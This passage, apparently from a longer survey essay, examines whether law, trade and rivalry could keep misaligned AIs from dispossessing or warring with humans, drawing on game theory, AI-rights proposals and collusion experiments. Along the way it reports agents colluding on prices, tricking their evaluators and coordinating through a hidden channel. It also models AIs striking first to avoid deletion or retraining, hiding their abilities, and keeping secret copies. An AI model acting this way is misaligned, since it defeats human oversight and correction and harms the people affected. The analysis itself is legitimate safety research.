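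Assadi is most interested in what he calls a treaty bot, an AI that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce it. In the AI 2027 scenario, for example, the American and Chinese AIs design one whose first duty is to uphold the treaty between them. Assadi worries that one party could hide a flaw in the enforcer while helping to build it, and that a less sophisticated party might not be able to find the flaw. Treaty bots might work well enough between two equally able AIs, but they are risky between unequal ones and much riskier for people, who would be the least sophisticated party to any treaty they joined.

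Rivalry among AIs could instead give one of them a reason to side with people. Suppose three misaligned AIs could overthrow humanity and each take a third of everything. One of them might do better by offering to defeat the other two with humanity's help, in return for 80%. The usual reply is that people cannot make a real deal with a superintelligence because they cannot check that it will keep its side. The deal would work only if the AI were already trustworthy, or weak enough after its victory for people to punish it.

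Mijic hopes to exploit such rivalry on a smaller scale. Each person would have AI representatives, as people now have lawyers, and the representatives would watch each other. If one moved against its client, the others would report it, with proof, for a reward. He says this would work even if they all hated their clients, as long as it was hard for them to collude. One critic asked what people would do if two advisers agreed on everything that could be checked within three months but disagreed about what would happen in five years. Mijic would go by their track records. A long record is useful evidence about routine advice, but an adviser could be honest for years so that people would believe it when it lied about something important.

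### Where the line would fall

Assadi accepts that AIs might replace current property law if they would gain more than they lost by switching. He considers three alternatives: rights for a single dominant AI, rights for those with superhuman skill at coordination, and rights for AIs simply because they are AIs. The first requires a fast takeoff, which he thinks unlikely.

Assadi argues against the idea of a law only for superb coordinators by comparing Amazon with a man selling ice cream on the beach. Amazon has elaborate contracts and organises hundreds of thousands of people. The ice-cream seller has no such contracts or workforce, but his cart is still safe. Assadi also doesn't think people's dealings with animals are a good guide to how AIs would treat people, because AIs can talk to people. Following Grace, he argues that ants could do useful jobs such as cleaning pipes, and that people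 don't trade with them mainly because they can't talk to them.

The ice-cream seller, however, is safe from Amazon because a state stronger than both of them protects him, and he votes for its government. If Amazon and companies like it ran the courts and the police, his cart would be safe only if they had a use for a rule that protected it. Assadi himself observes that when a far more sophisticated group has expropriated another, the two often had no shared legal system. People and AIs would start with a shared one, which is the main advantage people have.

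Matthew Barnett and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, discussed whether AIs would agree on a law that excluded humans. Dai imagined a future in which AIs had become rich peacefully and superintelligences produced everything, while people lived on dividends or taxes. The superintelligences would then gain by switching to a system that gave people nothing. They would only have to coordinate on the switch, and Dai thought it unwise to bet that such capable minds would fail to do so.

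Barnett answered that AIs would span every level of ability, so superintelligences might not produce most of the output, and a rule that dispossessed the least able would also dispossess many AIs. He added that quadrillions of AIs, however clever, might find it very hard to coordinate, and that people might eventually upgrade their own intelligence and keep up.

Dai replied that the superintelligences would by then know how to give lesser AIs whatever goals they liked, so the wide range of AIs would consist of large groups with shared goals, each of which could be treated as a single big AI. Dai also argued that before upgrading themselves, people would have to solve hard philosophical problems to avoid damaging their values, while some AIs would race ahead because they were reckless or had simple values that needed no such care.

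Dai's first reply weakens both Assadi's argument and Barnett's. Assadi's depends on lesser AIs seeing a robbery of people as a warning and going on strike, but lesser AIs that wanted whatever their makers wanted would see no warning in it. Barnett's spectrum of ability protects people only if the AIs along it have separate interests, which depends on who trains them and for what purpose.

Barnett is more convincing when he says that ability offers no obvious place to draw a line. But AIs looking for a focal point could use any difference they could all see, and the difference between biological beings and AIs is very easy to see. Assadi replies that most possible divisions, even most natural ones, never lead to war, and that coalitions might just as well include both people and AIs. He thinks AIs would be most likely to unite as AIs if people denied all of them rights, since they would then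 share a grievance.

There is a little evidence on how present AI agents treat outsiders. Psychologists have long known that people favour their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) tests whether agents built on language models do the same, and what changes when the outsiders appear to be human. It describes a bias that depends on what the agents believe. If the bias does work this way, protection for humans could fail when an AI is mistaken about who it is dealing with.

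### Conventions among AI agents

Researchers have begun to study how groups of AI agents settle on rules without anyone in charge. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered only its last five interactions and was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

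The whole population still converged on one letter, by about the fifteenth round for three of the four models tested. Groups of 200 also converged. Some letters won far more often than others, even when single agents had shown no preference for them at the start. Testing agents one at a time would therefore not have revealed which convention the group would adopt.

The researchers then added agents that always used a different letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was the convention. In one model, a population that started on the weaker letter abandoned it even without these agents.

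*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found the same lopsidedness with newer AI models and a mathematical model of large populations. Among copies of a DeepSeek model, a committed 3% could move everyone from one word to another, but moving them back took more than 63%. A group too small to move the others directly to a new convention could sometimes do so through an intermediate one, though fewer than a tenth of such two-step routes took less total effort than the direct route.

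If rules about property behaved like this, a small bloc of AIs might be able to overturn a rule that protects people, perhaps by first getting the others to accept a halfway rule. Nobody has shown that property rules do behave this way. The agents in these games owned nothing and did equally well with any letter they agreed on, whereas changing a property rule creates losers who may resist. Language-model simulations of societies are also still unreliable, as *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cautions.

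Other experiments give the agents conflicting interests. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents shared a fishery and could write and vote on their own rules. Self-government raised the chance that the whole community survived by 22.5 percentage points when fish were abundant, but this advantage disappeared when there were too few fish to keep all five alive. People would presumably also be safer under AIs' rules while land and energy were plentiful than once people and AIs needed the same land.

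Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, divided twelve agents into groups of four. Each agent received 10 units a round and could put some into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among the group, so the giver got back only 0.4 of each unit contributed. Contributions rose in all four models when the researchers asked agents each round what they thought others did and what one ought to do. The researchers stress that agents may contribute because they share a norm, because they are imitating each other or because it pays, and that behaviour alone can't show which. Likewise, if AIs had so far left human property alone, that alone wouldn't show why.

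### Collusion over prices

Experiments on price-fixing are closer to the situation Yudkowsky and Soares describe, because the agents gain at the expense of outsiders. Two shops earn more if they both keep prices high than if they compete, and their customers pay more as a result. Each shop is tempted to undercut the other, so collusion requires restraint from both.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents built on language models set prices repeatedly without communicating. The agents knew their own sales and profits but not the formula for demand. The table gives the average price compared with the competitive level.

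| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival | 7% |
| A larger model (32 billion parameters) and a smaller one (14 billion) | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

These results give Barnett some support, since collusion nearly vanished with five sellers and an economy would contain far more. But mixing models of different sizes, which more closely tests his argument about a range of abilities, had almost no effect on collusion. The larger model led in setting a high price and the smaller one followed.

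Making the agents more varied doesn't reliably prevent collusion either. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) set up markets with four sellers, each run by a cheap model from one of four companies. When all four sellers ran Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have earned, compared with 72% for Gemini, 24% for DeepSeek and none for GPT, whose prices drifted above what even a monopolist would charge. Mixed markets were on average no less collusive than single-model markets, although the market with one seller of each kind was less collusive. Gemini tended to raise the price for everyone and then earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents that priced just below it.

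The agents' pricing also depended on what they could see. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that agents kept prices high against copies of themselves when they set a new price every period and saw the full history of their rivals' prices. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing only every 25 periods moved towards competitive prices. This fits Duclaux and colleagues' finding that agents cooperate more when they know more about each other, and suggests that people could make collusion harder by controlling what AIs can learn about each other.

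*Institutional AI* (2026) studied pairs of competing agents under different forms of governance. According to Lee, its main result was that instructing the agents not to collude did not reduce collusion, but an outside mechanism that enforced the ban did. The enforcer in that experiment was not one of the colluders, but it might be if AIs ran the courts.

These agents were instructed to make as much profit as possible. They hadn't decided to exploit customers, but they ended up charging high prices, much as human firms sometimes do. The experiments show that AIs can coordinate at outsiders' expense without communicating. But the gains were small, the markets had only a handful of sellers, and the agents had nothing to lose if the arrangement broke down. A coalition to seize human property would have to hold together under far more dangerous conditions.

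Some recent incidents suggest that AIs might cooperate more reliably than selfish parties would. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on the incidents involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, in which agents worked together to trick the system evaluating them, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. Flint and colleagues mention agents that were supposed to run in isolation but found a shared channel, developed conventions for using it within hours, and within days agreed on a course of action outside their assigned tasks. The fear of being left out next restrains an AI only if it cares what happens to it, and an agent that will end its own run to help others may not care very much.

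## Would trade and legal rights give AIs a reason to keep the law?

An AI that doesn't care what happens to it has no reason to fear being left out of the law one day. But it may still have a goal that takes resources to reach, which would make anyone who supplies them useful to it. Killing its suppliers would end that trade at once. Peter Salib, a law professor, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein build on this idea in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, which the Virginia Law Review published in 2026. They argue that present law pushes people and AIs towards war, and that letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue could make peace more valuable to both. Unlike Assadi's argument, theirs depends on people having something to sell.

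Salib and Goldstein are concerned with AIs of moderate power, a wide range of systems that might win a war against people but would risk a lot by starting one. People can switch off a weak AI, and an AI that could crush everyone without losses has no reason to bargain.

### Why both sides might strike first

Under current law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company would rather have a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%, so it will want to retrain or delete the AI. If the AI resists, the police and courts will side with the company. The AI can foresee this, and might do better by disabling people first. An AI that killed only the chief executive would still be in danger from everyone else, so Salib and Goldstein assume that whoever attacks will try to defeat the other side completely.

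Their first table shows what each side would get. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell, and people's comes second.

| Present law | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1000 by attacking too and 0 by holding back. If people hold back, it gets 5000 by attacking and 3000 by holding back too. Attacking is better for it either way, and the same is true for people. The result is another prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1000 each, although they would get 3000 each if both held back.

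The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. If the payoff from a surprise attack were 2500 instead of 5000, two sides that trusted each other could live in peace without any new rights. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit, and they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. Their table assumes that striking first would be this advantageous and shows what would follow.

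Threats of punishment would probably do little to deter an AI that already expects its owner to delete it. Like Grafen's desperado, such an AI has almost nothing left to lose.

### A right not to be harmed

People might instead promise not to delete AIs or change their goals without their consent. Owners could still make an AI work for them all day, so people would then choose between exploiting it and leaving it alone.

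| Rights against harm | People exploit the AI | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AI obeys | 1500, 3500 | 3000, 3000 |

People do better by exploiting the AI whatever it does. When they exploit it, the AI gets 1500 by obeying and 1000 by attacking, so it obeys. This peace depends on people continuing to exploit the AI, because if they left it alone, it would gain by attacking them.

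It is also fragile. The rights have to give the AI more than 1000, or it will attack. They also have to leave people with more than 3000, or they will stop exploiting the AI and expose themselves to attack. So there must be more than 4000 to divide. If a one-sided attack brought 3999 instead of 5000, no rights of this kind could keep the peace.

An AI would also have little reason to believe the promise. Whatever these rights give to AIs is taken from people, so people will be tempted to take it back. An AI that expects them to do so is back in the situation shown in the first table.

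### What contracts add

Ordinary buyers and sellers also face a prisoner's dilemma. The buyer would like to take the goods without paying, and the seller would like to take the money without delivering. Salib and Goldstein use these payoffs:

| What the two parties do | Without an enforceable contract | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Both perform | 3 each | 3 each |
| One performs, the other cheats | 0 for the performer, 5 for the cheat | 2 each |
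| Neither performs | 1 each | 1 each |

If a court makes cheaters pay damages, the reward for cheating falls from 5 to 2, which is less than the 3 from an honest deal. Most people then keep their agreements without anyone going to court.

A contract in which people and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, because no court would survive a breach to enforce it. But courts could enforce small bargains. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on a goal of its own. Each side gives up something it values less than what it gets, so both gain, and they can trade again the next day. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each has 5,001, slightly more than it could have got from a surprise attack.

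| Repeated trade with contracts | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AI trades | 0, 5000 | more than 5000 each |

With trade and legal rights, an AI does best by keeping the peace if it expects people to do the same, but if it expects an attack, it still does better to attack first. Salib and Goldstein think that granting rights early would help, because people would be giving something up while AIs were still weak, which would show that people meant to cooperate. The law would be a focal point that helps each side expect the other to cooperate, as well as a source of penalties.

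### How long the trading has to last

The article's appendix works through a three-round game with smaller numbers. Each side gains 4 in every round in which both keep their contract. A side that attacks while the other is trading ends the game with 10 in total and leaves the other with nothing. If both attack, each ends with 2. Two sides that have dealt honestly enter the last round with 8 each. Trading once more would bring each to 12, which is more than the 10 from attacking, so neither gains by attacking. The same comparison holds in the first two rounds. If the game had only two rounds, trading in both would give each side just 8, and both would attack immediately.

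This version depends on the odd rule that an attacker ends with 10 however much it has already earned. But an AI that had spent its earnings on finding prime numbers would still have them after attacking. If it could keep its 8 and add 10, attacking in the last round would leave it with 18, compared with 12 from trading. Each side would foresee this and try to strike first, so both would attack in the first round.

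Trade, like the fear of being next, keeps the peace only if neither side can see it ending soon. Salib agreed when Filan interviewed him in *44*, a June 2025 episode of the podcast. Filan joked that nobody should then look into how long human work will stay valuable.

Even in an endless game, trade beats a surprise attack only if the players are patient. The article plays this down, saying that discounting would in general just mean more rounds. But if each side values the next round at 99.9% of the present one, trade at 3 a round is worth at most 3000 in total, however long it lasts, and a surprise attack worth 5000 is still better. For trade to be worth more than 5000, each side has to value the next round at more than 99.94% of the present one. That is less demanding than it sounds if rounds are short. With one round a day, it means valuing next year at about 80% of this year.

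A bigger problem is that traders in the model grow richer forever, while a conqueror gets a fixed 5,000. A victorious AI would presumably go on producing things. If it could earn 2 a round by itself, trade with people would add only 1 a round and would take more than 5,000 rounds to overtake conquest. If it could earn 3 by itself, trade would never catch up. So the argument depends on how much people add to what AIs could do without them.

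The real cases that support the argument are good reasons to think that trade discourages violence, but they have the same limit. In each case, both sides had something the other wanted to keep buying. Salib observed that the United States could easily seize Guatemala's natural resources but buys its coffee instead. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

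### Would AIs still hire people?

Even if AIs become better than people at everything, AIs might still gain by hiring people, because of comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice is faster, but half an hour of her time is worth $500, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty.

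Kulveit's objection about copying applies here, since Alice gives up $500 only because there is one of her. Suppose she could run a copy of herself for half an hour, using $5 worth of chips and electricity. The copy would do the tax return while Alice went on billing clients, so she would pay Betty no more than $5. If copies became a hundred times cheaper, she would pay no more than five cents. Alice would always hire Betty at some price, so the theory remains true, but Betty can't live on that pay. Kulveit notes that the theory is compatible with wages ten thousand times below the minimum wage. At such wages, explaining a job to a slow human could easily cost more than the human's work was worth.

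Cheap copies would also weaken the restraint on AIs. If an hour of Betty's work saves Alice five cents, Alice loses only five cents an hour by never dealing with Betty again.

Salib and Goldstein agree that AIs won't run short of time, since they can copy themselves, but expect them to run short of chips or energy instead. If chips are scarce, another copy uses chips that could be doing something more valuable. An AI that wants only to find prime numbers might then prefer to hire people to look after its servers, so that none of its chips have to run a repair robot. It could pay them in things it has plenty of, such as electricity or vaccine formulas. If energy is scarce, however, Salib and Goldstein say the AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans, who also need energy to live, "starve in the dark".

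This is a good answer to the claim that copying makes AI labour free, but it works only while chips are the bottleneck. AIs that were short of chips would have good reason to build more chip factories. As chips became plentiful, copies would get cheaper until AIs ran short of something else, perhaps energy, land or raw materials, all of which people need too. Salib and Goldstein reply that a powerful AI might solve an energy shortage by building fusion reactors, and then run short of chips again. Perhaps it would, but people's safety would still depend on which resource ran short next.

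They have other reasons to hope that human work will keep its value. People may remain better at a few jobs where training data is scarce or human hands work better than robot ones. AIs trained on human writing might come to prefer that people do certain things. And if AIs were too expensive to hire for ordinary jobs, people would go on hiring each other. That might keep people fed, but only trade with AIs gives AIs a reason to spare them.

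Salib conceded much of this to Filan. He said there was no guarantee about wages, and that if there were far more workers than AIs needed, wages could fall almost to zero and everybody would die. He thought this was a very important area for research.

### Trading with ants

People who doubt that AIs would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, takes their reasoning to be that ants have nothing people want, and that people could just take it if they did. She thinks this is broadly wrong, and that the main obstacle is that people can't talk to ants. Ants may also lack the concepts to understand a deal, and the memory to keep one they made five minutes ago. If people could offer the ants in a kitchen a plate of honey in the garden in return for leaving, both sides would gain. AIs and people can talk to each other, so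 they don't face the main obstacle.

Grace is right that being much stronger than someone doesn't make trade with them pointless. The honey example also shows that a weak party can sell its cooperation as well as its labour. An AI might pay people to move off a piece of land if that were cheaper than fighting them for it.

But being able to talk is not enough for trade. One reader asked how ants would clean a cafeteria floor even if they agreed to do it for five kilos of sugar. They might be unable to plan the work, to tell when the floor was clean, or to find the bin if someone had moved it. Filan had a similar worry about people working for AIs. If people were hired to sweep around servers, the servers might be so finely tuned that people could touch some parts only with one kind of broom and other parts not at all. Explaining this might take longer than doing the job. Horses are also a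 discouraging example, because people could communicate with them well enough to put them to work for thousands of years, but replaced them when engines became cheaper.

### If AIs grew rich

AIs that can earn and own property might end up owning nearly everything, as Mowshowitz expects. Salib and Goldstein think wealth alone wouldn't lead AIs to attack, because the decision would depend on whether they would gain more from war than from peace. In their example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side could therefore expect to get 40% of the resources on average by fighting, and would prefer any peaceful division that gave it more. But a side that would almost certainly win, and destroy little in the process, would accept only a division that gave it nearly everything, as in Przeworski's argument about elections.

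Hanson argued that a small share of a vast economy might still be plenty. The greater danger is that AIs would use their money to become so strong that they no longer needed any bargain. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. AIs could not improve their own abilities without human oversight, or buy weapons or political influence. They would have to report how they used their computing power, and they would have no right to privacy or to copy themselves freely. Penalties would have to be much larger than the immediate harm, because an AI's first steps towards power may harm nobody.

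Rights would help to enforce these duties, since an AI that owns something can be fined, whereas under present law an owner can do little to an AI beyond retraining it or switching it off. But somebody must still be strong enough to collect the fine. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could prepare a system to cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked, which would hurt AIs far more than people. The system might deter an attack if AIs couldn't disable it first.

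In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that granting personhood to today's most advanced systems would be unjustified and disastrous. One of their main concerns is losing control of AI. Salib and Goldstein answer that, for AIs of moderate power, the alternative to rights is an early war. Their case for rights is weaker for anyone who thinks people could keep such AIs under control or decide not to build them.

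### Would people keep their side?

Salib and Goldstein expect people to respect AIs' contracts because people would profit from those contracts. They doubt people would keep a promise made out of kindness, citing factory farming. Foreign companies are a more hopeful example. They can't vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because that would drive away their business.

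Governments don't always see their interest so clearly. The article mentions the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the property of rich merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism and used the money to find more victims. This damaged Portugal's trade, but the Inquisition kept the proceeds while the rest of the country bore much of the cost.

AI companies would face a similar temptation. A company now keeps everything its AI earns, so giving the AI rights would make the company poorer, at least while it can still control the AI. Salib acknowledged to Filan that the proposal is radical for the companies, because OpenAI could no longer claim all of an AI's time or shut it down for offering its services to someone else. Like Assadi, he suggested giving the maker a share of the AI's revenue, but only until investors had earned some maximum return.

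The proposal would also restrict some safety measures. Salib said that monitoring a misaligned AI so closely that it always does what its owner wants would count as an attack in the model. He would still allow monitoring that detects lawbreaking.

Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AIs rights too early would not be a serious mistake, because people would probably unite to override those rights after a frightening incident. This partly undercuts their case for rights, since an AI could conclude that its rights would last only until some other AI did something terrible. The easier it is for people to revoke the rights, the less they help to keep the peace.

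### Where the law stands

American law does not recognise AI systems as persons with rights and duties. Legislators in 12 states have introduced bills against AI personhood since 2022, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted theirs, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Tennessee's bill passed the state senate by 26 to 6 and the house by 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026*. Oklahoma's house passed a similar bill by 94 to 2.

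The early bills mainly targeted rights for animals and nature, and AI was an afterthought. A later bill in Washington state, introduced after voters in one city gave legal rights to a river, lists AI alongside weather and atmospheric gases. Newer bills deal with AI directly. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would do the same and also bar people from marrying AI systems.

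Some sponsors give religious reasons, but many worry about companies escaping blame. LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* reports that a Kentucky legislator has requested a bill for 2027 to stop people from avoiding criminal responsibility by blaming an AI. The worry is reasonable, because if an AI could be sued in its own name, a company might give its riskiest work to an AI that owned almost nothing, leaving victims with no one to sue who could pay damages. Any law that let AIs own property would have to keep their makers liable.

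The bans change little for now, since AI systems had no rights to lose. They mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. If Salib and Goldstein are right that early rights would show AIs that people intend to cooperate, the bans signal the opposite.

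Proposals in the other direction are mostly modest. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) proposes that states could deny personhood now, but with bans that expire after, say, ten years unless legislators renew them. A major scientific finding about AI minds could also trigger a review. An AI Frontiers article expresses doubt that today's language models should have legal personhood, but suggests trying narrow forms of legal status on a small scale.

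The existing bans may leave room for one such trial, because they don't settle whether AI agents that are not legal persons can run a company, which is a legal person. If they can, agents could manage a firm that owns property, signs contracts and sues, and researchers could see whether the risk of losing the firm's money makes the agents more careful to keep the law.

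## Can legal promises survive a large shift in power?

Any law that people and AIs both accept reflects how strong each side is when they accept it. If AIs later become much stronger, the same law might leave them with far less than they could take by force. States face a similar problem when a rival grows, and political scientists analyse it with the bargaining model of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational enemies ever fight, since war is destructive and they should be able to find a settlement that both prefer. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, applies the model to people and AIs of roughly human-level power, and argues that the things that usually keep rivals at peace may be missing between them.

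### What each side would accept

Suppose people and AI are dividing a prize worth 1, such as the world's land, energy and factories. AI would win a war with probability p, and each side would lose c by fighting. If they fight, AI can expect p − c and people can expect 1 − p − c. Both sides therefore prefer any settlement that gives AI between p − c and p + c to war.

If p is 0.2 and c is 0.1, that range runs from 0.1 to 0.3. A law that gives AI 0.2 is safe even if neither side likes the other, because both would expect less from a war than they already have. AI would expect 0.1 instead of 0.2, and people would expect 0.7 instead of 0.8.

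If p rises to 0.9, AI can expect 0.8 from a war and will accept no less. It then has no selfish reason to keep a law that still gives it 0.2.

The stronger side would weigh its losses from fighting against what it could win, so those losses could be enough to protect people who owned very little. But the losses also shrink as the gap in strength widens. As in his work with Salib, Goldstein leaves out AIs that could win almost without loss.

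### Why people might strike first

People who expect power to shift to AI may go to war before it does. Suppose there are two periods, each with a prize of 1, and people care equally about both. AI's chance of winning a war is 0.2 in the first period and 0.9 in the second. The winner of a war in the first period gets both prizes.

If people attack at once, they have a 0.8 chance of winning 2, and they lose 0.1 from the fighting either way, so their expected payoff is 1.5. If they keep the peace, they can get at most 1 in the first period, when AI might give up everything to avoid an attack. In the second period AI will accept no less than 0.8, so people can get at most 0.2. Peace therefore gives them at most 1.2 in total, and they do better to attack.

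| Outcome over both periods | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| War in the first period | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Peace, with AI giving up all it can | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Peace, with the old law kept throughout | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Both sides would do better by keeping the old law throughout than by going to war, so AI has good reason to promise in the first period that it will keep the law. But in the second period it could get at least 0.8 by threatening war, rather than the 0.2 it would get by keeping its word. People can work this out in advance and will not rely on the promise. This is a commitment problem, and it arises even when neither side has any secrets. It also doesn't require people to expect an attack later. Fearon points out that a declining state starts a preventive war because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival had grown stronger.

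*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a general condition for this kind of war. In the example, the condition is met if what people can secure by fighting now plus what AI will be able to secure by fighting later exceeds the total to be divided. The sum is 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.3 and the total is only 2, so no peaceful bargain can satisfy both sides. If AI's chance of winning rose only to 0.6, the sum would be exactly 2 and peace would be just possible.

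An advantage from attacking first can cause the same trouble even if AI's abilities don't grow, as it does in Salib and Goldstein's model of present law. Fearon compares states in this position to two gunslingers without a sheriff. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help them, because whoever is killed can't retaliate later. Suppose AI would win 35% of the wars it started and 10% of the wars people started. With the same costs as before, AI would need at least 0.25 of the prize to refrain from attacking, and people would need at least 0.8. These shares add up to 1.05, so no division of the prize would keep both sides from attacking.

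People and AI might be in a somewhat better position than that. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, a 2026 paper, treats the confrontation as an assurance game, in which both peace and mutual attack are stable. Salib and Goldstein hope to create the same kind of game through trade. Fearon thinks two states in such a game could easily settle on peace by talking. But talking would not be enough once AI could gain by attacking people who wanted peace.

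### Why AI might be a harder case than a rival state

Even without a shift in power, two sides may fight because they disagree about who would win. Suppose AI puts its chance of winning at 0.5, people put it at 0.2, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of what is at stake by fighting. AI will accept no less than a 0.4 share and people will offer no more than 0.3, so they fight, although some settlement would have been better for both whatever the true odds.

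They could try to correct each other's estimates, but each has a reason to exaggerate, and some evidence loses its value once the other side has it. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan had much better intelligence, but explaining how it planned to win would have helped Russia stop it. An AI that had found a flaw in a country's air defences would be in the same position, because people could fix the flaw once the AI revealed it.

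Goldstein expects people and AIs to find it especially hard to agree on the odds of winning a war. Nobody knows how to turn a benchmark score into those odds, and there has never been a war between people and AIs to learn from. Much of the fighting might happen in computer networks, and biological weapons that would devastate people might do nothing to AIs. People may also be overconfident, because many can't imagine AI as anything but an obedient tool.

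Some of this would make both sides unsure without making them disagree. Goldstein replies that people and AIs may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. That is possible, but people can test an AI thousands of times before it is strong, which no government can do with a foreign army. The tests would help only if the AI didn't hide its abilities, and in the two-period example, it has a good reason to hide them. If people don't foresee the shift, they won't strike, and the AI gets 0.2 in the first period and at least 0.8 in the second.

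His argument about commitment is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone making a mistake. A rival state usually takes years to build an army or an industry, but AI systems sometimes gain new abilities suddenly. They improve as developers add data and computing power, and may eventually speed up their own improvement. It is also somewhat unclear whom an AI's promise would bind, since developers replace their models every few months, while a state that signs a treaty normally still exists ten years later.

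Goldstein adds that people and AIs lack focal points for limiting a war. Armies spare enemy civilians partly because they want the enemy to spare their own. AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory for people to spare in return, and their data centres may be in human cities. He suggests creating more symmetry by giving AIs territory, perhaps Antarctica, or citizenship in democratic states. But land and votes would also give AIs power, so these measures could cause the shift that people feared.

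### What could make the promise believable

One remedy is an outside enforcer. In the example, AI gains 0.6 in the second period by abandoning the old law, so the promise becomes believable if the enforcer is able and willing to impose a larger loss. Losing trade could be part of the penalty if AI still needed what people sold. Otherwise the penalty would probably have to come from other AIs.

Enforcement does not have to be perfect. Let k be the probability people assign to AI keeping the old law in the second period. If both sides follow the law in the first period, people can expect at most 0.8 + 0.8k + 0.2(1 − k) from peace, which is more than the 1.5 they expect from war if k is above about 83%. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about states. It asks how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not trample them if powerful AI gave it a decisive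 advantage. This looks very hard if rivals are sure that the United States would get this advantage and abuse it, but modest reassurance might be enough if they are unsure.

#### Slowing the shift

A slower shift would also help, up to a point. Powell discusses a model in which two states bargain over land that makes its owner stronger. They never fight as long as each small concession changes their relative strength only slightly. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over whether AIs may improve themselves or whether people may switch them off, because even a limited concession shifts some power. Powell's account weakens this argument, because in it rivals can bargain over limited shifts. If war destroys a fraction d of everything, patient states fight only if a concession makes the chance of victory jump by at least d/(1 − d), which is 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth.

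Many small shifts can still add up to a large one. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin, 2017) shows that relatively slow but persistent changes can also cause a preventive war. For example, suppose people and AI are competing for a prize worth 1 a year for 100 years, war would destroy a fifth of what remains, and AI's chance of winning rises from 0.2 to 0.9 in ten equal yearly steps. If people attack at once, they can expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 100, or 64. If they wait ten years, AI could expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 90, or 64.8, from fighting. People could then get at most 35.2 over the century by keeping the peace, so they do better to attack now.

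If people had looked only one year ahead, they would have seen nothing to fear, since AI could demand only about 21 by then. If the same rise took 60 years, people could get up to about 68 from peace and would have no reason to attack. A slow takeoff therefore makes peace easier only if it is slow compared with the length of time people care about.

#### Limiting AI's strength

An AI could also make its promise believable by limiting its own strength. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state wouldn't give up some of its future power to avoid an attack. In his basic model, war never happens if the two sides can bargain over the sources of their strength. An AI in the two-period example could remove people's motive for attacking by keeping its later chance of victory below 0.6. The United States showed similar restraint under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922,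 when it agreed to limit its fast-growing navy and scrapped ships, some of them unfinished.

Battleships are easier to count and destroy than the things that make AI powerful. An AI can't scrap knowledge as a navy scraps a ship, and it might keep a hidden copy of anything it claimed to have deleted. Chips used to design medicines could also be used to plan a war, so limiting them would mean giving up some of the benefits of AI. Chadefaux notes that a country might refuse to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. An AI company that held back would also risk falling behind its competitors.

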